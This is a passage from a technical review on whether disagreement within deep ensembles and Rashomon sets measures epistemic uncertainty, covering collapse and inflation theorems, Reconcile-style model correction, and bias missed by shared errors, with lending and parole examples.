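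The theorem does offer a test, because it implies that mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n. If the seed part on CIFAR-10 fell twentyfold between 5% of the data and all of it, it would at least respond to data as epistemic uncertainty should. Jain and Bates report only how the ratio of the two parts changes with dataset size, which doesn't show how fast the seed part itself falls.

They suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. Averaging M networks does make the prediction more stable, because it divides the variance due to seeds by M. But the extra networks add no information about the world, so the instability they remove does not come from a shortage of data. For someone who uses the average of a large ensemble, the variance due to data is the better guide to how much the prediction would change with another training sample.

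The experiments show that seed variation is a stable property of an input. Ranking inputs by it gives nearly the same order after the training data are reweighted, so a lender who used it to select applications for human review would not get an arbitrary list. The list would also rank applications by data variation if inputs with a large seed part tended to have a large data part. Jain and Bates fit a line through the two parts, but the only rank correlation they report is between the ensemble and the seed part, which both measure seed variation.

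Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that disagreement between seeds mainly reflects the randomness of training, so they also vary the training objective. One member learns from all the examples in each batch, another only from the half with the highest loss, and the rest from shares in between. The researchers emphasize high-loss examples because these may resemble cases that become more common after deployment. The members' predictions define a credal set, as in the method of Löhr and colleagues. The resulting ensemble recognized off-distribution images better than ordinary ensembles and other credal methods did, and was also better at choosing which medical cases to leave unanswered.

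These results show that seeds are not the best source of disagreement for such tasks, but they don't show that the new disagreement measures uncertainty about f*(x). Suppose all the training examples have identical inputs and 70% of the outcomes are "yes". With unlimited data, the member that learns from every example predicts 70%. The member that learns from the hardest half predicts 50%, because any other prediction increases the average loss on the half it fits worst. The two would disagree by 20 percentage points even though the data fully determine the probability.

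## The objection that disagreement measures the training procedure

When two models still disagree after seeing unlimited data, the disagreement must come from how the researchers trained them. Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that ensemble disagreement generally reflects training, and proves two theorems about it. In one setting, the networks come to agree although nobody knows the answer. In the other, the size of their disagreement depends on the scale the analyst chooses for the random starting weights. Young also challenges the idea that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data would remove.

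### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Suppose inputs come from two regions, A and B. In region A, every label is a fair coin toss. In region B, a hidden bit makes every label "yes" if it is 1 and "no" if it is 0. Both values are equally likely. All the training data come from A, and we want to predict a label in B.

The labels from A have the same distribution whatever the hidden bit is, so they contain no information about it. The right prediction for B is 50%, whether there are ten training examples or ten million. Someone who knew the bit would know B's label, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The mutual information between B's label and the bit stays at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however much data arrives from A, but a single label from B reduces it to zero.

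The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty therefore conflicts with the usual measure, mutual information. Young quotes the definition by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal (2017), in which epistemic uncertainty is what can be "explained away given enough data". By that definition, the uncertainty about B isn't epistemic if "data" means more training data, but mutual information includes all of it.

The natural reply is that "enough data" can include data from elsewhere. Young agrees that this removes the conflict, but points out that whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data the analyst can collect. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts:

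- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true function.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with enough data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

In a noisy version of the example, the hidden bit sets the chance of a "yes" in B to either 90% or 10%. The total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 is mechanism-reducible. Two equally weighted models that predict 0.9 and 0.1 give the same figures.

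In practice, a few training examples may come from B. If one example in 1,000 does, more of the same data will eventually reveal the bit, but slowly. Without noise, the average uncertainty left after n examples is 0.999ⁿ · ln 2, which is 0.627 nats after 100 examples, 0.255 after 1,000 and 0.005 after 5,000. So an analyst who can collect only 100 examples is left, on average, with nearly as much uncertainty as if none came from B.

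Young also proves that when the training region contains no information about the hidden quantity, more data from it never reduces the mutual information and can increase it. Total uncertainty cannot rise on average when more data arrives, so any increase in this epistemic part comes with at least as large a fall in the aleatoric part. For example, suppose the hidden bit and the outcome are independent coin tosses, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Knowing the bit would not help predict the outcome before the report, but would determine it afterwards. The epistemic part therefore rises from zero to ln 2, and the aleatoric part falls by the same amount.

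*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) describes another kind of uncertainty that no amount of data removes. In a large network, many sets of weights compute the same function, so the weights can remain uncertain even when the function is known. The uncertainty in the two-region example matters more to a user because it affects the prediction.

The division has a practical use. A lender that has only lent to salaried employees may be very unsure about self-employed applicants. More records of salaried borrowers might not help, while a few loans to self-employed people would. The lender can't tell from a single figure for epistemic uncertainty which data to collect. But this is a problem with the definition, and it also applies to an exact Bayesian posterior. It does not yet count against disagreement as a measure, because models drawn from the posterior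 over the hidden bit would disagree by the right amount.

### Networks that all learn the same hedge

The collapse theorem explains why trained networks may not behave like draws from that posterior. It concerns networks trained across many small datasets, each with its own hidden bit. The network takes a whole dataset as input and predicts the answer for a new case. Prior-fitted networks, which train on artificial datasets and then predict on new ones, work this way.

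In the noisy example, the chance of a "yes" in B is 90% in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half. The labels from A give no clue to which kind of task it is. A network that always predicts 90% has an average log loss of

−½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1 ≈ 1.20,

while one that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes every network toward 50%, whatever its seed.

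Young's theorem generalizes this. Suppose the networks can express the best prediction, no other prediction does as well, and training gets arbitrarily close to it. Then mutual information and similar measures of disagreement between the networks fall to zero. The true epistemic uncertainty does not change, because it depends on the problem, not on the training.

Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, trained on a constant supply of new tasks and given 12 coin tosses from A as input. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. The ensembles' estimate was 0.231 after ten training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000. The early estimate came from the random starting weights, so it was not a partial success. In a large ensemble drawn from the posterior, half the networks would predict 90% and half 10%, and the estimate would be about right. But each of those networks would have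 a much higher loss than one making the hedged prediction, so training eliminates them.

However, each trained network still expresses the uncertainty in its own prediction. A prediction of 50% has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which is the correct total. The ensemble splits this total incorrectly, attributing almost all of it to chance when more than half comes from ignorance. The error does not affect a lender who acts only on the predicted risk, but one considering a trial in region B would wrongly conclude that there is almost nothing to learn there.

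We can recover the split without an ensemble if the network also trains on tasks that include labels from B. After one "yes" from B, the right prediction for the next case rises from 50% to 82%. If both outcomes were only coin tosses, it would stay at 50%. The size of this change shows how much there is to learn. So the theorem is a good reason not to use disagreement for networks whose training already averages over the hidden bit, but it doesn't show that those networks are overconfident.

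### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

An ordinary deep ensemble trains on a single dataset, and many functions may fit that dataset perfectly. Young's inflation theorem covers the simple case of linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise in the outcomes.

Take two weights and the prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The only training example has the input (1, 0) and the outcome 2. Each member of the ensemble draws both starting weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α, then trains by gradient descent on the squared error:

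1. The model's prediction for the example is w₁, so training moves w₁ to 2.
2. Changing w₂ has no effect on the error, so w₂ keeps its random starting value.
3. For a new input (a, b), each trained model predicts 2a + bw₂. The variance across the ensemble is α²b².

The training data fix the weights along one direction and leave them free along the other. Disagreement equals the squared initialization scale, α², times the square of the input's component along the free direction. With more weights, it is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the component of the input x orthogonal to all the training inputs.

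To compare this with the true epistemic uncertainty, we need a prior. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ in every direction, the exact posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². It can be far too large or far too small, depending on how the analyst initialized the networks. The table gives the variances for three inputs in the two-weight example.

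| Input | Ensemble, α = 0.1 | Exact posterior, τ = 1 | Ensemble, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| (1, 2) | 0.04 | 4 | 36 |

Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 models, at 11 initialization scales between about 0.03 and 10. The median error was 1.9%. An ensemble's variance matched the posterior's only where α happened to equal τ.

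A similar effect occurs in real networks. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and found that larger starting weights made the trained models differ more in their outputs.

### The right order on the wrong scale

Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty appears in neither theorem's formula for disagreement, which is too strong for the inflation theorem. The ensemble's variance and the posterior variance both contain ‖Px‖², which measures how much of the input the training data leave undetermined. The inputs are in the same order in all three columns of the table. A lender who sends the most uncertain tenth of applications to a loan officer would send the same ones whatever the value of α.

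Disagreement also responds correctly to new data in this setting. The model has 60 weights, and each independent example removes one free direction. For an input in a random direction, the average variance is two-thirds of its initial value after 20 examples, one-third after 40 and zero after 60. The posterior variance falls by the same proportions.

The analyst can even estimate the correct scale. In this example, the average prediction of a large ensemble equals the posterior mean, so its squared error on a new input is τ²‖Px‖² on average. If the squared errors on held-out cases are typically 100 times the ensemble's variance, the analyst can multiply the variance by 100. This requires held-out inputs with components in the free directions, which inputs from the training region may lack.

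A wrong scale can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the outcomes for the input (1, 2) have a noise variance of 1. The true epistemic share of the total variance is then 4/5, or 80%. The ensemble estimates this share at 4% with α = 0.1, which suggests that more data would be nearly useless, and at 97% with α = 3.

Ranking the inputs correctly also depends on the prior having the same spread in every direction. Suppose there are three weights and the training data determine only the first. An analyst's prior gives the second a standard deviation of 1 and the third a standard deviation of 5. One input lies two units along the second direction, and another lies one unit along the third. With α = 1, the ensemble gives variances of 4 and 1, while the posterior gives 4 and 25, so the ensemble ranks the inputs in the wrong order. Changing a variable's units, such as recording income in dollars instead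 of thousands of dollars, can cause the same error.

### Whether neural networks keep the right order

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) shows that, for extremely wide networks trained on squared error, an ensemble's spread matches that of a posterior only if two kernels are multiples of each other. A kernel is a function that measures how closely two inputs are related. The first kernel describes how the outputs of a randomly initialized network vary together. The second, the neural tangent kernel, describes how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another.

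In Young's linear model, the covariance of the initial functions is proportional to the tangent kernel, so only the scale is wrong. This proportionality fails when a network trains all its layers, because the tangent kernel then includes contributions from the earlier layers. An ordinary ensemble of such networks therefore can't be interpreted exactly as a sample from a posterior, even after correcting the scale.

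He and colleagues describe two repairs. The analyst can train only the last layer, or add a fixed random function to each network to supply the missing variation. In the limit of infinite width, either repair makes each trained network an exact draw from a posterior. The second repair follows the same idea as random prior functions. Its ensembles make less confident predictions than ordinary ones, and in some tests they handled off-distribution inputs better. The prior still comes from the network's design, so an analyst has to decide whether it is credible.

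*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) studied wide networks of finite size. In these networks, the random starting weights determine both the function that the network computes before training and how it learns from each example. Both effects cause disagreement in the final predictions. On a small problem, disagreement from the starting function was related to an input's distance from the data, while disagreement from the learning process was related to the angle between the input and the data. Removing one source changed which inputs an ensemble flagged as unfamiliar, and sometimes improved detection. So in these networks, the training procedure affects how inputs rank by disagreement as well as the scale of the disagreement.

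Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reached a similar conclusion with random feature models. Such a model is like a network with one hidden layer whose units keep their random initial values, so that only the output weights are trained. The output weights start at zero, so the ensemble's members differ only in their hidden units. When each model has more hidden units than training examples, the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many units. The ensemble's variance is therefore the expected squared gap between a model of the chosen size and an infinitely large one, which measures how much the prediction would change if the analyst used a much larger model.

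Whether that gap also reflects a lack of data depends on the hidden units. If their outputs are normally distributed, the variance for an input x is

r²(x) · S / (D − N − 1),

where r²(x) is the posterior variance of a matching Gaussian process, S measures the size of the fitted function, D is the number of hidden units and N is the number of examples. Here too the order is right and the scale is arbitrary. With six examples, increasing the number of hidden units from 200 to 2,000 divides the disagreement by about ten, but the posterior variance stays the same.

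The ranking can also be wrong with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and are standard in neural networks. Dern and colleagues fitted models with 200 ReLU units to six points on a wavy curve and found that the ensemble's variance had a substantially different shape from the posterior variance. They conclude that ensemble variance does not generally correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty. Their simulations with random features used only six or 12 training examples, so they don't show how often the ranking is wrong in large networks.

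One could still call the gap to a larger model a kind of epistemic uncertainty, since a larger model would remove it. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) analyzes how uncertainty changes with the data, computation and model class available to the learner. In those terms, Dern and colleagues' ensembles measure what a larger model would change. Someone who uses that measurement to decide where to collect data needs to know what more data would change.

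### Which random choices create the disagreement

Direct evidence that the training procedure matters comes from pools of networks that Apicella and colleagues trained, varying one source of randomness in each. They also trained a pool in which the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout all varied. They measured disagreement by ambiguity, here the share of test cases on which any two good models give different labels.

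On ISOLET, a dataset of recordings of spoken letters, the networks trained with 64 examples per step had an average accuracy of 86.3% whether the starting weights or dropout varied. But the standard deviation of the accuracy was 1.7 percentage points when the starting weights varied and 0.8 when dropout varied. The wider spread leaves fewer networks close to the best one, which explains why varying the starting weights often gave a smaller Rashomon set, even though its members disagreed more.

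These results support the objection in one sense, because what the data leave unknown cannot depend on which seed a researcher holds fixed. A defender can reply that networks with the same starting weights are a poor sample of the plausible functions, and that an ordinary ensemble varies everything. On the three non-image datasets, the pool in which everything varied behaved much like the pool in which only the starting weights varied. So most of the disagreement that retraining can produce comes from the starting weights, and an ordinary ensemble includes it.

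The pattern is weaker for images. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but stayed mostly below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the source of randomness made little difference. Apicella and colleagues used a different network design for images, so they cannot tell whether the data or the design explains the weaker pattern. They also found that a small share of test cases accounted for most of the disagreement on several datasets. If those cases were the same whichever source varied, the training procedure would mainly affect the amount of disagreement. Ranking the test cases by disagreement within each pool of models and correlating the rankings would test this.

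In language models, disagreement depends heavily on how much training the ensemble members share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures disagreement by how much the loss falls when the members' predictions are combined. Some of the models shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining text in different orders. The paper's fitted curve implies that models that separate halfway through training show about 63% less disagreement than fully independent runs. Training small add-on modules on a shared network, a popular way to build an ensemble because it takes little compute, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with retraining all the weights from the same point. Readers therefore can't interpret the amount of disagreement without knowing how the ensemble was made.

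### Which theorem fits real ensembles

Young places an ordinary deep ensemble closest to the inflation theorem, because it trains on one dataset that many functions fit. The collapse theorem applies to networks trained across many tasks. Practical ensembles fall between the two, since analysts stop training early and tune the starting weights. This classification helps the defenders, because the collapse theorem is more damaging. If disagreement is zero for every input, rescaling cannot restore the ranking of inputs, whereas the inflation theorem leaves that ranking intact.

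Large language models are a harder case because they train on one enormous collection of text but also learn to infer the task from the text they receive, as the networks in the collapse theorem do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement among language models shrinks as the models get larger but doesn't vanish. Making the models ten times larger reduced it by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. In the small models that the researchers trained themselves, more training text made little difference after an early phase.

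That result is far from what the collapse theorem predicts, probably because the theorem's assumptions fail. A model of fixed size cannot express the best possible prediction, so different runs can settle on different approximations to it. The result also doesn't match sample-reducible uncertainty, which should keep falling as the amount of text grows. Other kinds of network come closer to collapse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the members of an ensemble gave very similar predictions despite different starting weights.

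Some apparent collapse comes from the measure itself. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the average prediction for a yes-or-no question is 95%, which has an entropy of 0.199 nats. Two members disagree most when one predicts 100% and the other 90%, which gives a mutual information of only 0.036 nats. With 20 members, 19 can predict 100% and one 0%, which gives the full 0.199. A larger ensemble therefore helps when the average prediction is confident. It would not have helped in Young's experiment, because the average was near 50% and even two members could have shown the full uncertainty.

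The defenders' best evidence is about ranking. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much each model still had to learn about a passage by comparing its predictions with those of a reference model, usually a much larger one. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this gap better than the entropy of a single model's prediction did. Leftover noise from the starting weights would do that only if the data determined where the noise survived, as in the linear example. However, the comparison misses any error the reference model also makes.

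## The view that large disagreements are errors the data can correct

If two models give the same applicant different risks of default, at least one of them is wrong, whatever caused the disagreement. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that when such disagreements are common, a modest number of recorded outcomes is enough to identify which model is wrong and correct it. Two models that disagree widely may be equally accurate, but at least one of them could be made more accurate.

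### The probability of a single outcome

The argument starts from a difficulty in predicting what individuals will do, which philosophers call the reference class problem. An applicant takes out a particular loan once and either repays it or defaults, so nobody can observe how often that person would default. A lender can only measure default rates in groups, and every applicant belongs to many groups. If 5% of people with the applicant's income default, but 20% of people with the applicant's card debt do, the data don't determine which rate applies. Grouping people by all 23 variables in the credit data doesn't solve the problem, because the applicant may be the only person with that exact record.

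To show how little the outcomes can settle, Roth and colleagues describe a forecaster who knows only the date. Suppose it rains on about half of all days. Each day may have a 50% chance of rain, or half the days may have been certain in advance to be wet and the rest certain to be dry. Because each date occurs only once, no record of past weather can distinguish the two.

However, a model that gives every person a probability also implies an average for every group, and a lender can compare that average with the group's outcomes. If the two clearly differ, the model's individual probabilities can't all be right.

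### How a disagreement refutes a model

Suppose that for 10% of applicants, one model always predicts a higher risk than the other. Its predictions for this group average 0.6 and the other model's average 0.4. The group's true default rate must be at least 0.1 away from one of these averages. With 1,000 labeled cases from the group, the observed rate has a standard error of at most 0.016, so an error of 0.1 is easy to detect.

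The repair is to add the gap to each of the model's predictions for the group. Let f be the model's prediction, y the outcome (1 or 0), and Δ the observed rate minus the average prediction. Within the group, the squared error falls by

E[(f − y)²] − E[(f + Δ − y)²] = 2Δ·E[y − f] − Δ² = Δ².

Over all applicants, the average squared error falls by the group's share times Δ², which is at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 here. That is small compared with a typical squared error of 0.2, and a tenth of a tolerance of 0.01. Both models could therefore belong to the same Rashomon set even though the group's outcomes are clear evidence against one of them.

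Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Reconcile. The analyst chooses a difference d that counts as a disagreement and a share a of cases on which disagreement is acceptable, then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the cases on which the two predictions differ by more than d. Stop if they make up less than a share a of all cases.
2. Separate the cases where the first model predicts more from those where the second does. Otherwise, differences in opposite directions could cancel out in the averages.
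3. For each of these groups and each model, compare the average prediction with the observed rate. Choose the group and model for which the group's share times the squared gap is largest.
4. Add the gap, rounded to a fine grid, to that model's predictions for that group.
5. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

The procedure must stop because each round removes a minimum amount of error. While it continues, the models disagree on at least a share a of cases, so one of the groups in step 2 has a share of at least a/2. The average predictions for that group differ by at least d, so one of them is wrong by at least d/2. The correction therefore lowers the squared error by at least (a/2)(d/2)² = ad²/8. Rounding can cost up to half of this. Since squared error can't fall below zero, two models that start with errors B₁ and B₂ need at most

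16(B₁ + B₂)/(ad²)

rounds. When the procedure stops, the predictions differ by more than d on less than a share a of cases.

With d = 0.2, a = 0.05 and starting errors of 0.2, the limit is 3,200 rounds. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,517 runs of the procedure on pairs of models from five datasets, including COMPAS. The procedure stopped after one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly every run, the models ended within 0.2 of each other on every case, and their squared errors generally fell. However, the two models in a pair could start with squared errors as much as 0.05 apart, so some were clearly worse than their partners, and it is less surprising that data could correct those.

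The guarantee extends to new applicants only if the labeled cases come from the same source as those applicants and were not used to train either model. It can also require many labeled cases. Suppose an analyst with the same d and a wants 95% confidence that the models disagree on new applicants at most five percentage points more often than on the sample. The general proof requires well over ten million cases because it allows for up to 16,000 rounds. If the analyst limits the procedure to seven rounds, the same reasoning requires only about 9,000 cases.

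### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Disagreement implies avoidable error even before anyone looks at the outcomes. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an identity for the squared error (MSE) of the average of two models:

MSE(average) = [MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂)]/2 − D/4,

where D is the average squared difference between their predictions. If two models differ by exactly 0.2 on 10% of cases and agree on the rest, D is 0.004. Averaging them then gives an error 0.001 lower than the mean of their errors, whatever the outcomes are.

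The identity also limits how much good models can disagree. Suppose a class contains the average of any two of its models, and two models each have a true squared error within ε of the best in the class. Their average can't have a lower error than the best model, so D is at most 4ε. If ε is 0.01, their typical (root-mean-square) difference is at most 0.2. Large disagreement in such a class therefore means that at least one model has an error well above the best model's.

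The identity doesn't explain why a model falls short of the best one. The analyst may have stopped training early or chosen a wide tolerance, but a small training sample can also be the cause, and that shortfall is epistemic uncertainty in the ordinary sense. The cause also matters when Reconcile removes a disagreement. If the lender already had the 1,000 outcomes on file, the models had been trained without using available evidence. If the lender had to make 1,000 new loans to get them, the disagreement was a correct sign that data were missing. So a fall in disagreement after correction counts against disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty only when the outcomes were already available.

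Some disagreement isn't due to missing evidence. Roth and colleagues attribute the Rashomon effect to restrictions on the model class, and their corrected models may fall outside the original class. In the square example from Marx and colleagues, every linear classifier gets at least one corner wrong, even though each corner's label appears 25 times in the data.

Reconciling two of these classifiers removes all their errors if they err on diagonally opposite corners, because each corrects the other. If they err on neighboring corners, one predicts "yes" for both of those corners and the other predicts "no" for both. The observed rate of "yes" across the two corners is 50%, so the procedure moves both models to 50% there. Both models then give a 50% prediction for half the points, even though the data show those points' labels with certainty. A third classifier can repair one of the two corners,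 but the agreement between the first two gives no sign that a repair is needed.

### Removing disagreement from a larger set

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, adapted the idea to many models at once. For each of four datasets, they trained logistic regressions, tree ensembles and neural networks, and kept the 25 with the lowest squared error on held-out validation data. They tested three methods, separately and together:

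- Pairwise reconciliation takes the pairs that disagree most and finds the validation cases on which one model predicts clearly more than the other. It shifts the predictions of the less accurate model on those cases, giving equal weight to the observed labels and to the original average of all 25 models. If this lowers the squared error there, it makes the same shift for test cases on which the two models disagree in the same direction.
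- Local patching corrects each model separately, using the outcomes of similar validation cases. Unlike reconciliation, it can therefore change a prediction that all the models share.
- Outlier correction flips training labels that strongly contradict the models' average prediction, then retrains the models.

Pairwise reconciliation removed far more disagreement than the other two methods. The table gives its results on test data, averaged over ten random seeds. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which two models differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs. Both accuracy columns show the percentage change from averaging the original 25 models to averaging the reconciled ones.

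| Dataset | Outcome | Change in disagreement rate | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | −99.7% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| COMPAS | Recidivism within two years | −99.8% | −0.7% | +0.4% |
| Folk Mobility | Moved home within a year | −90.5% | +1.0% | −0.1% |
| Folk Travel | Commute over 20 minutes | −96.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% |

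The fall in disagreement does not by itself show that the labels corrected anything. Replacing every model with the average of all 25 would remove all the disagreement without using any labels and, by definition, leave the accuracy in this comparison unchanged. Pairwise reconciliation partly does this, since half of each shift is toward the original average. A gain in accuracy is better evidence, but reconciliation clearly beat both the plain average and the best single model only on Folk Mobility. Accuracy is a coarse test, though, because probabilities can improve without changing any predicted labels.

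Some corrections may also have reflected noise. The method accepts groups of as few as 15 validation cases, for which an observed rate can have a standard error of 0.13. It also checks each shift on the same cases that determined it.

The other two methods were less successful. Local patching reduced the disagreement rate by 19% to 40% but lowered accuracy on all four datasets, possibly because it used only five neighboring cases. Outlier correction made reconciliation less effective at removing disagreement. It also risks treating chance as error, because the label isn't necessarily wrong when an applicant with a 5% risk defaults.

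### Where correction fails

The guarantee is weak for small groups. After reconciliation, the two models' average predictions for a group with share g of the population can still differ by up to a/g + d. With a = 0.01 and d = 0.05, that is 15 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of applicants. For a group that makes up 1%, the formula gives 105 points, which is no limit because predictions can't differ by more than 100. Collecting more labels allows a smaller a, but 5,000 labeled cases include only about five people from a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants. The standard error of their default rate would be up to 0.22, too large to show whether a prediction of 0.6 or 0.4 is more accurate.

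Off-distribution inputs have no outcomes to compare with the predictions. Reconcile therefore could not resolve the disagreement in Young's hidden-bit example, where all the labels come from the wrong region.

Even where the procedure works, it corrects only group averages. Two models might both end up predicting a 50% risk for everyone in a group when half its members have a risk of 10% and the other half 90%. The models would then agree even though each member's risk remained uncertain. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee agreement but not truth.

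The agreed answer isn't unique either. Behzad and colleagues reconciled whole collections of models and found that the order mattered. On the Adult data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another 0.146. An applicant's reconciled score can therefore depend on which models the analyst compared first. The question can be reopened later, but only if someone proposes a new model that disagrees. Roth and colleagues show that an analyst can test a very large number of such challenges on a single labeled dataset by adding a little random noise to each test.

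### The case for keeping disagreement visible

Haghighat and colleagues argue that reconciled predictions are harder to challenge than those of any single model. That is an advantage if the labels showed that the alternatives were wrong. If the procedure mostly pulled the models toward their average, the lender has learned nothing new about a rejected applicant, but the applicant has lost the evidence that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

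Roth and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves. They imagine a man named Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two corrected models still disagree, and who gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. They reply that because such people are few, it is practical for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or use the prediction that favors them. Both options require a record of who those people are, which the per-person measure of disagreement proposed by Frohnapfel and colleagues would provide.

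Singh and Castillo tested the rule of using the most favorable prediction on people leaving prison in Catalonia, where a scoring system informs parole decisions. They built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy. For about 70% of the 1,881 people in the test data, all 78 models predicted the same outcome. The models disagreed about the rest, who were mostly close to the cut-off, so the rule predicted that these people would not return to prison. Singh and Castillo defend the rule because it follows the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant, and because prisoners rarely have the information to contest a score themselves.

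Compared with single scoring models, the rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17% to 31%. The average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%.

These results don't establish that disagreement identified the people about whom the data were least informative. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, partly because people released recently count as non-reoffenders only after five years. Models trained on such data tend to overstate risk, so lowering scores near the cut-off could have helped even without information about disagreement. Comparing the rule with a higher cut-off for a single model, set to label the same number of people as likely to reoffend, would show whether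 the disagreement itself was useful.

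## What disagreement misses because all the models share it

Comparing models cannot reveal an error that they all make. Suppose 25 good models put an applicant's risk of default between 9% and 11%. The models are right if the true risk is 10% and badly wrong if it is 40%. Measures of disagreement depend only on the predictions, so they are the same in both cases.

### Noise, bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's expected squared error into three parts. Let the outcome for an input x be y = f*(x) + e, where e is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f(x) be the prediction of a model trained on a random sample with a random seed, and let f̄(x) be the average prediction over all such samples and seeds. Then

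E[(y − f(x))²] = σ² + (f̄(x) − f*(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²].

This follows from writing y − f as e + (f* − f̄) + (f̄ − f) and squaring the sum. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in a new outcome has mean zero and doesn't depend on the training data, and because f̄ − f averages to zero by definition.

The three terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. The noise is aleatoric. Bias and variance are both epistemic, since someone who knew f*(x) would have neither. But disagreement among retrained models estimates at most the variance.

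Fitting straight lines to a curve shows what disagreement misses. Suppose the true function is x², with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. As data accumulate, the least-squares line approaches x − 1/6, which predicts 0.333 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. The table shows roughly how much lines fitted to different samples vary at that point.

| Examples per sample | Standard deviation of the lines' predictions | Error of the average line | Error in standard deviations |
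|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.083 | 39 |

More data make the lines agree more closely on the wrong value, and a posterior over straight lines would narrow in the same way.

A Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance does better here because its range of predictions stops narrowing as data grows. If the set includes every line whose average squared error is within 0.007 of the best line's, its range covers the true value at every x from 0 to 1, even with unlimited data. But only someone who already knew the curve could tell that 0.007 was enough. With a tolerance of 0.001, the range at x = 0.5 would be about 0.30 to 0.36, which excludes the true value.

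### Shared errors that look like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" because they leave out bias and part of the variance. They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error is the gap between the true function and the best model in the class, as with the straight lines.
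- Estimation bias is the gap between that best model and the average trained model. It comes from limited data and from regularization, which means techniques such as early stopping that keep a model from fitting noise.
- Data uncertainty is what this report calls data variation.
- Procedural uncertainty is seed variation.
- Distributional uncertainty arises when the cases a model meets in use differ from its training data.

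A large neural network can represent almost any function, so Jiménez and colleagues expect little approximation error from it. They are more concerned about estimation bias, because regularization reduces variance but increases bias. For example, halving every coefficient in a set of linear models halves the spread of their predictions but also moves their average prediction halfway to zero. The models then agree more but may be further from the truth.

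One demonstration of the problem uses artificial data with y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise of variance x⁴. Below x = 0.4, the curve completes more than seven waves with little noise. Above 0.4, it falls smoothly but the noise is much stronger. Only about 18% of inputs fall below 0.4, so a sample of 100 has about 18 points to trace all the waves.

A deep ensemble of ten networks missed the waves. Its members nevertheless agreed closely there, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. The estimate of noise was far too high. Each network learns the noise variance from its own squared errors, and these include its distance from the true function:

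expected estimate of the noise variance = σ² + (f*(x) − f(x))².

The straight line has the same problem. At x = 0.5, it would lead to an estimated noise variance of 0.047 instead of 0.040.

With 100 training examples, the ensemble's average variance was 0.007 (a standard deviation of about 0.08), while its average bias was 0.147. With 500 examples, the variance fell to 0.004 and the bias to 0.100. More data from the same source reduced the bias, so the bias was epistemic even by the narrow definition that Young criticizes.

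### What an ensemble's spread captures

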